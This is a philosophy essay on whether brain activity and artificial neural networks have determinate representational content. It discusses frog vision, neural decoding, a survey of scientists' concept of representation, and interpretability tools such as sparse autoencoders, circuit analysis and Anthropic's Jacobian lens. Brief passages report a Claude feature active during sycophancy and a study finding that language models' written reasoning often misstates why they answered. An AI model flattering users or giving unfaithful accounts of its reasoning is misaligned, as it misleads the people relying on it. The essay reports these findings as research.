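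The main argument for Egan's view is that the content of the frog's activity is indeterminate. Orlandi (2026) replies in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that a toad's neurons may represent something even if we can't specify exactly what. Orlandi adds that some attributions are clearly worse than others. Whatever they were trying to explain, nobody would say that the frog's cells represent the temperature of the pond.

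Orlandi also objects to Egan's claim that the same kind of state could have had another content. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge, depending on what it is part of. It doesn't follow that an altimeter measures height only if we choose to describe it that way. This is a good reply, but people decide what to use a barometer for. For the reply to apply to toads, natural selection has to take the place of those decisions, and we have just seen that it may not determine whether the content is food or a moving shape.

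Another critic, Heemskerk (2025), thinks that content does help to explain things, and in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* describes Egan's gloss as a way for scientists to market their research. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call Egan's realism about structures in the brain and her pragmatism about their contents "uneasy bedfellows". One reason to agree with them is that neuroscientists often decide which cells belong together by what the cells respond to, so it may be difficult to say which structures are real without mentioning what they respond to. Egan could answer that "responds to" is a causal notion and doesn't yet mean "represents".

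If Egan is right, Crane's imposition claim is too weak for brain activity, because the theorist adds the content itself as well as making it more orderly. Egan applies her view beyond frogs and early vision to any mental state, including her own thoughts about Paris or Napoleon, so she can't agree with Crane that conscious thoughts have content of their own. Crane's regress of interpreters is also a bigger problem for Egan than for Dennett, because a gloss is something that a theorist actually thinks or writes. If the theorist's thought has content only in a gloss, we have to ask who provided that gloss.

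### What can a classifier find in the brain?

Looking at the brain directly may not avoid these problems. A neuroscientist can train a classifier to tell from recordings of brain activity which pictures people saw, as Mei and colleagues did. Researchers who can decode information from a pattern of activity often take this as strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this the "decoder's dictum" in *Decoding the Brain* and argue that it is false. De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, likewise denies that such methods show which patterns represent the pictures' categories.

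The basic problem is that the classifier may use information that the brain doesn't. Everything the rest of the visual system gets from a photograph comes through the signals that leave the eye, so those signals must contain enough information to distinguish a rabbit from a hammer. A sufficiently powerful classifier could therefore use them to identify which of the two someone was looking at. But few people would say that the eye represents rabbits. The signals need a lot more processing before the difference between rabbits and hammers affects what the person does.

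A classifier can also succeed when the researchers are wrong about the code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which features of decimal numbers were enough to decode the same numbers in binary. For example, the last binary digit is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even numbers (nine is 1001 and six is 110), so we can work it out from the decimal number without knowing anything about the rest of the binary code. If a brain stored numbers in something like binary, researchers who expected a decimal code could still get good results, and would wrongly take them to confirm that the code was decimal.

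The frog also shows that accurate decoding may not settle what the activity represents. Suppose we recorded the frog's cells in the pond and trained one classifier to detect flies, one to detect food and one to detect small dark moving things, and the third was right 99 per cent of the time and the others 95. This result would fit Neander's view, but Millikan never claimed that the content was whatever the activity correlated with best. She could reply that the frog, like the smoke alarm, has a lot of false alarms.

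Decoding the information does not show whether the frog uses it. To find that out, we could suppress the activity and see whether the tongue stays in, or check whether the frog responds more slowly when the pattern is fainter. Such experiments can show that a pattern affects behaviour, and so exclude cases like that of the rabbit and the eye. We could not learn from them whether the frog's cells represent food, because suppressing the cells would stop the frog from catching food, flies and pellets alike.

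### What do scientists mean by "represents"?

Philosophers disagree about what makes activity in the brain represent something. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to find out whether neuroscientists have a clear idea of their own. They recruited researchers mostly by email, and 736 people completed the survey. They analysed the answers of the neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers who met their criteria. The survey described imaginary experiments in which part of someone's brain responded to pictures of faces, rather than asking for definitions. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the activity "represents" faces, is "about" them or "identifies" them. They also rated "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about".

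Four studies each examined a factor that might affect whether activity counts as a representation. In the first, some participants read about a single neuron and others about a whole brain area. In the second, the area responded either only to faces or to both faces and houses. In the third, some participants also learned that the area belonged to a larger network that recognises faces. In the fourth, an area that responds to faces responded on one occasion to a house, and participants said whether this was a mistake.

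When asked directly, a large majority said that cognition involves representations, but they were much less sure about the examples. Neuroscientists and psychologists readily said that the brain area responded to faces, processed them or carried information about them. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented them. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

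Whether the activity was in one neuron or a whole area made little difference. Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces, but Favela and Machery did not find clear evidence of this among neuroscientists. They also found no evidence that the larger network affected anyone's use of the word, though on theories like Millikan's, what the rest of the brain does with a response should matter a great deal. In the fourth study, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that the area had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less reluctant to call it a mistake.

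Favela and Machery concluded that the scientists' concept of representation is probably imprecise. The last result especially struck them, because philosophers generally agree that anything that represents can misrepresent. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. If scientists don't think brain activity can misrepresent either, they may not distinguish representations from signs like smoke. Favela and Machery suggested that scientists either make the concept more precise or stop using it, but did not say which.

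The results have other possible explanations. A participant with a perfectly precise concept may have chosen the middle of the scale because the story didn't tell her enough. Others may have denied that there was a mistake because they thought of the content differently. For example, the front of a house can look a bit like a face if it has two windows above a door. If the area represents anything with that arrangement, it represented the house correctly, just as Neander's frog represents the pellet correctly.

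In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) accepted the results but objected to the conclusion, because scientists may find the concept of representation useful even if they can't sort brain activity neatly into representations and everything else. *Experimental philosophy of science (2026)* develops the objection with the example of researchers who study disinformation as if it were a virus. They can borrow models of how diseases spread, although disinformation contains no DNA or RNA. A survey that asked them whether a particular false story was a virus would not show why the comparison is useful. Similarly, thinking of the brain as representing things may help scientists come up with questions and decide what to look at, even if they can't say exactly which activity does the representing.

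This is a reasonable defence of the word, but realists like Shea should be wary of it. Nobody thinks that disinformation is literally a virus. If "representation" is useful to neuroscience in the same way, that supports Egan's view that talk of content can be useful without describing a special relation between the brain and the world.

In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa regard the ambiguity as normal in a science that is still making progress. Favela and Machery have since become more accepting of it too. In a later summary, *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, they added a third option, which is to tolerate the imprecision, as biologists have with the concept of a gene. According to The Transmitter (2025), they argue in a follow-up paper that it may be all right for researchers to use "representation" in slightly different ways,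 and that this may even help different disciplines communicate.

Favela and Machery's survey provides little evidence about whether scientists consider the contents themselves indefinite. It asked whether activity represented faces, but it did not offer a rival content, such as "face-shaped patterns", and ask whether there was a fact about which was correct. Somebody who is unsure whether to call the frog's activity a representation may still think that, if it is one, it definitely represents food.

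## What fixes the label given to a part of an artificial neural network?

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models, that was strong when Claude processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When they amplified the pattern, Claude kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that other bridges can activate the pattern. So the pattern could be labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "famous bridges", much as the activity in the frog could be labelled "fly" or "food".

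Researchers can find out far more about a network like Claude than about a frog's brain. The people who run an artificial neural network can read or change any of the numbers that make it up, then run it again. If two labels still fit equally well after every such test, no hidden fact inside the network decides between them. A fact outside it still could, such as how the network was trained, if a part gets its content from its function.

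We can also describe a network in numbers, without using propositions, and check how well a label fits that description. Crane had no such description of the worldview to compare belief reports with.

### Units and directions

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the activities of units in the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the results. It then often applies a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative totals with zero. A language model uses many layers to calculate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text.

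Researchers can label a single unit or a direction, which is a pattern across several units in fixed proportions. Suppose two units have activities of 3 and 1, and a unit in the next layer gives each a weight of 1. Its total is 3 + 1 = 4, and we would say two parts contribute to it. But we can plot the activities as a point on a graph, three across and one up, and turn the axes by 45 degrees. The point stays where it is, but its coordinates become 2.83 and −1.41. On the same axes, the weights change from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0). The total is still 4, since 2.83 × 1.41 is 4 after rounding, but only one part now contributes to it because the other has a weight of 0.

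The total fits both descriptions equally well because a change in one set of numbers offsets a change in the other, as with Lena's probabilities and desirabilities.

Nonlinear steps limit this freedom. Suppose each part turns negative activity into zero before passing it on. On the original axes, 3 and 1 stay as they are. On the new axes, −1.41 becomes 0, which moves the point to (2, 2) on the original axes. A later unit that takes input only from the first original unit would receive 2 instead of 3. So we can't turn the axes at this step without changing what the network does.

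Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that we can reorder the units, or double what goes into a unit and halve what comes out, without affecting the network's output. Neither change would give us a reason to relabel a unit. But large language models also have a "residual stream", a set of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. No nonlinear step acts on those numbers one at a time, so we can rotate the axes fairly freely if we adjust the weights to match.

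Even where single units have a special status, they may be hard to label, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often label a unit by collecting the sentences that activate it most. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this method can mislead in the language model BERT. The top sentences for one unit seemed to share a theme, but the theme changed when they took the sentences from a different collection of text. Anyone who had used only one collection would have had good evidence for the wrong label. The unit had not changed, so it presumably responded to something more complicated than either theme. That would be a case of partial fit, and a longer description might have removed the problem.

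### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a network's activity, as neuroscientists train classifiers on brain scans. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activity whether a particular square held a black tile. When the researchers changed this activity to match the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. As with the brain, researchers had to alter the activity to show that the network used this information.

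But the researchers chose which labels to test with the probe. When it is Black's turn, the black tiles are also the tiles of the player about to move, so "black" and "belongs to the player about to move" fit the activity equally well. On White's turns, the black tiles belong to the other player, so a researcher can compare turns to find out which label fits better.

A sparse autoencoder does not need a question in advance. It is a small additional network that turns an activity pattern into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original pattern from that list. In Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the quantity that training reduces is essentially

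|x − x̂|² + λS(f),

where x is the original activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version and f is the long list. S is larger when more of the list is active, and λ sets how much this counts against a good reconstruction. Each item in the list adds its own direction to the rebuilt activity. Researchers call these items features and label them by looking at the text that activates them.

The Golden Gate Bridge pattern came from this kind of autoencoder. The largest in that study had 34 million features, but only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting.

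Some labels describe what a network does rather than what it represents. For example, one feature was active when Claude was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may be active during sycophancy without representing it, much as a muscle is tense whenever somebody smiles.

Many researchers hoped that autoencoders would find the network's real features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, one obstacle is that no method based only on rebuilding the activity can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data without further assumptions. For example, if every text in a collection mentioned both thunder and lightning or neither, an autoencoder could rebuild the activity just as well with one feature for both as with two.

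### Is a blue square one feature or two?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and none of its features can be broken down further. They trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and used two existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, another small model.

They first added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had lacked information they carried. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. Others made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information that was already there.

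However, a larger autoencoder may combine features that a smaller one keeps separate, as well as adding missing ones. Leask and colleagues explain why with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and would need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and would need only "blue square". Since training rewards using as few features as possible at once, it favours the nine combinations, even though "blue" and "square" seem more basic.

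To find out whether this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had found. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so a feature like "Einstein" may contain a good deal that isn't in its parts.

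Both autoencoders indicate that there is a blue square. Researchers can disagree about how to divide that content and still agree about what it is. The blue square example therefore doesn't show that the network's content is indefinite, just as being unable to count Ana's belief about the milk and eggs didn't make that belief indefinite.

Paulo and Belrose found differences that are harder to explain in this way. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They then paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Only 42 per cent of the features had a close match. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent.

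Two autoencoders can find different features in the same network even if it has one fixed set of real features, because each might find only some of them. But we would then expect fewer and fewer unmatched features as researchers trained more autoencoders. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine, on average about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight, and the share was falling so slowly that it seemed to level off well above zero.

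Some of the unmatched features may be noise, since features that several autoencoders shared had better labels on average. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent features, and so did longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is best seen as a useful way of dividing up the activity, not a complete list of what the network uses. This is close to Crane's view of propositions. Their results support the conclusion for the features that current autoencoders find, but Leask and colleagues leave open whether another method could find canonical ones.

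### A small network with thousands of explanations

Researchers also want to know how a network's parts work together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of this kind meets the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough for them to check every possibility.

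First, they removed units and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 smaller networks, called circuits, that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations such as "and" and "or". They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, and more than 45,000 altogether.

Finding many sufficient circuits in a network need not mean that the facts about how it works are indefinite. Suppose a committee of five votes unanimously for a proposal that needs three votes. Ten different groups of three had enough votes to pass it, and there is no answer to which group did, but everything about the vote is definite. Similarly, a network with more units than it needs can contain many sufficient circuits, and the correct description is that all of them were at work.

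The interpretations, however, can attribute different operations to the same unit. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when inputs A and B are both 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count activity above 0.5 as "yes", the unit computes "A or B". If we count only activity above 1.5, it computes "A and B". Méloux and colleagues kept only interpretations that also fitted later units, which would rule out some thresholds, but hundreds of interpretations per circuit remained.

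In this example, though, "the unit adds up its inputs" is a better description than either. We have to choose between "and" and "or" only because we have decided that every unit must be a logical operation. Some of what Méloux and colleagues found may therefore be descriptions that each fit only partly, rather than rival descriptions that each fit fully.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. "Exclusive or" can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for A without B and then for B without A. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers run it on one input, replace some of its activity with activity from a different input, and see whether the output changes as it should if the network follows the algorithm.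 Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way, and both passed perfectly. Together, the two algorithms matched the network in 159 different ways.

None of the researchers' networks had just one explanation, and larger networks had more than smaller ones. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

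These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might be different. "Exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, whereas a language model can be given a practically unlimited number of texts. Networks that had to learn several operations at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four operations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 sufficient circuits in its last few layers alone.

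### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Testing an algorithm in this way requires a mapping that specifies which activity in the network counts as which step of the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind such tests and presents it as a way to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's inner workings. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be.

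A sufficiently complicated mapping from a network's states to an algorithm's states can do the algorithm's computation itself. Similarly, a dictionary that gives a paragraph for each item could "translate" a shopping list into a chapter of a novel, but the story would come from the dictionary. If every algorithm can pass a test, passing it is no evidence of which one the network uses.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping. Most researchers use linear mappings, which allow only weighted sums. This makes sense because the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums, so one of its units could extract in one step whatever a linear mapping can extract from the current layer's activity. A more complicated mapping might find information that the network could use only after much more processing, such as the difference between a rabbit and a hammer in the signals that leave the eye.

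But Sutter and colleagues note that the theory itself does not require linear mappings, and they see no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Some information may also be stored nonlinearly. Leask and colleagues mention that GPT-2's activity for the days of the week forms a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. A single direction, with one day at each end, would fit this badly.

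Méloux and colleagues discuss another weakness of tests by intervention. Replacing activity can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and so switch on a pathway that is normally idle. An explanation that passes the test may then describe what the network could do rather than what it does. Some researchers reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This standard is reasonable for an engineer, but two incompatible explanations could both meet it.

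A better way to choose between most labels is to use each one to predict how the feature will respond to new cases, then check the predictions. If "the Golden Gate Bridge" is right, the feature should not respond when Claude processes pictures of other red suspension bridges. If "famous bridges" is right, it should respond to Tower Bridge in London. The feature may instead respond strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, weakly to other suspension bridges and hardly at all to other kinds of bridge. We would then need a table of its responses to describe it accurately, because no short label would be quite right.

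Paulo and Belrose measured how well short labels work. They wrote explanations of their features and tested each on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a typical label is informative but omits or misdescribes a good deal, which is roughly what we would expect if the imposition claim were true.

New cases can't decide between some labels. A network that receives only text encounters the Golden Gate Bridge only through what people have written about it, so the labels "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" make the same predictions about every possible input. Chalmers asks a similar question, whether a language model's states are about words or the world, and calls it tricky. To answer it, we need a theory of what gives a state its content, as we did with the frog.

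### From features to sentences

A feature's label is usually a word or phrase, whereas we report beliefs with sentences. Chalmers argues that words don't fully specify what a network represents. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We would also need to know the network's attitude to the proposition, since representing that a war has begun is very different from having the goal of starting one. He therefore calls for "propositional interpretability", which would explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions.

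Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists an AI system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning and a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will achieve it. A complete log might be endless, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests recording only active judgements or the most important attitudes.

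Some existing work comes close to finding single beliefs. Kevin Meng and colleagues identified activity in the language model GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can make the model complete the sentence with "Rome" instead by changing weights in that part of the network. The altered network also generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when Rome comes first, as in "Rome has a tower called", it does not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

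It is hard to say whether this network believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The belief would explain its travel advice, but the network fails to connect the two when the question starts from Rome. This is another case of partial fit, like the child who half understood "sister". Chalmers himself suggests something like Schwitzgebel's in-between believing for cases where a language model's answer depends on the wording of the question.

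Chalmers does not assume that AI systems contain sentences, and he thinks even a thermostat has goals and representations in an undemanding sense. Crane could accept a thought log as a useful model of the system, but people might mistake it for a transcript. Each line of the log must contain an attitude and a sentence, so the entries would be tidy even if the network's state were as mixed as Sam's opinion of his son. Chalmers sees part of this problem and says a log may need new notation for contents that our language can't express.

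A simpler way to get sentences is to have a language model write out its reasoning before it answers. But a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which Chalmers cites, suggests that this reasoning often misstates why the model gave its answer. Similarly, many participants in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they had not made.

Other tools work directly on the activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes several. One inserts an activity pattern into a prompt and has the language model put it into words. Another trains a network to answer questions about the pattern. A third, the natural-language autoencoder, turns the pattern into text and then tries to rebuild the pattern from the text alone. These tools can express relations that single words can't, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they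 require more resources and may add details that are not in the activity.

The natural-language autoencoder has the best built-in check, because a description that left out too much would produce a poor reconstruction. But a good reconstruction would not guarantee that the text was true in its ordinary English meaning. The part that writes the text and the part that reads it could come to use a phrase as a private code for something else.

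All these tools also produce sentences whether or not the activity has anything like the structure of a sentence. Researchers could test whether it does by training several tools independently on the same activity. If they all produced "Greg lives in Italy", that would suggest the network had combined the name and the country in that way. If one produced "Greg lives in Italy", another "Greg comes from Italy" and a third "Greg is on holiday in Italy", it would be more plausible that the activity only connected Greg with Italy and the tools had added the rest.

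### Words that a network is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a simpler tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of a language model, they calculate how a small change in the layer's activity would affect the model's output, now or later in the text, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives them a direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. When the activity points strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to produce "spider" if an occasion arises, though it may never produce the word.

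The researchers tested the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was prominent in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" part of the activity with an equivalent "ant" part, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time. The label "spider" is well supported here because it predicts what happens both when the activity occurs naturally and when they alter it.

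The lens captures only a small part of Claude's activity, however. When Gurnee and colleagues recorded this activity in response to requests to talk about various concepts, the part that the lens could put into words accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. But that small part had a large effect on what Claude reported. When they had Claude think of, say, a sport and replaced only this part with the corresponding part for another sport, the new sport became one of the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder did this in only 5 per cent.

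One experiment suggests that the two parts can conflict. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part that the lens could read. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. This makes it hard to say what language the network took the passage to be in, as in the case of Sam and his son's paintings, except that here the researchers caused the conflict and know where in the network it lies.

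Gurnee and colleagues compare this readable part to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. Dehaene and Naccache, two leading proponents of the theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and some of the experiments grew out of their discussions with the Anthropic team. The analogy might seem to offer a test of Crane's comparison claim, with the readable part as the conscious side and everything else as the unconscious side.

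But that would work only if the network had conscious states. The comparison claim concerns conscious episodes, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has any experiences. They studied "access", meaning that information is available for reports and reasoning. According to *J-Space*, a blog post on the Hugging Face website, their results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. If it has none, its readable states are as unconscious as the rest, and the comparison claim does not apply to them.

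Even if Claude were conscious, the lens would be poorly suited to this purpose. Its readings look definite because it can only list items from a fixed vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a way of tricking a language model with hidden instructions, shows up as two separate entries. Activity outside the part the lens can read can also be quite precise. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks the lines at about the right place, although no numbers appear in the lens.

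The imposition claim applies to networks whether or not they are conscious. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the network combines the three. We naturally turn them into "a spider has eight legs". The network must relate the animal to the number somehow, or swapping in "ant" would not have produced 6. But a table that pairs animals with numbers could do that without the word "has". Until researchers find out how the network combines these concepts, we can't tell how much of the sentence was already in the network and how much we have added.
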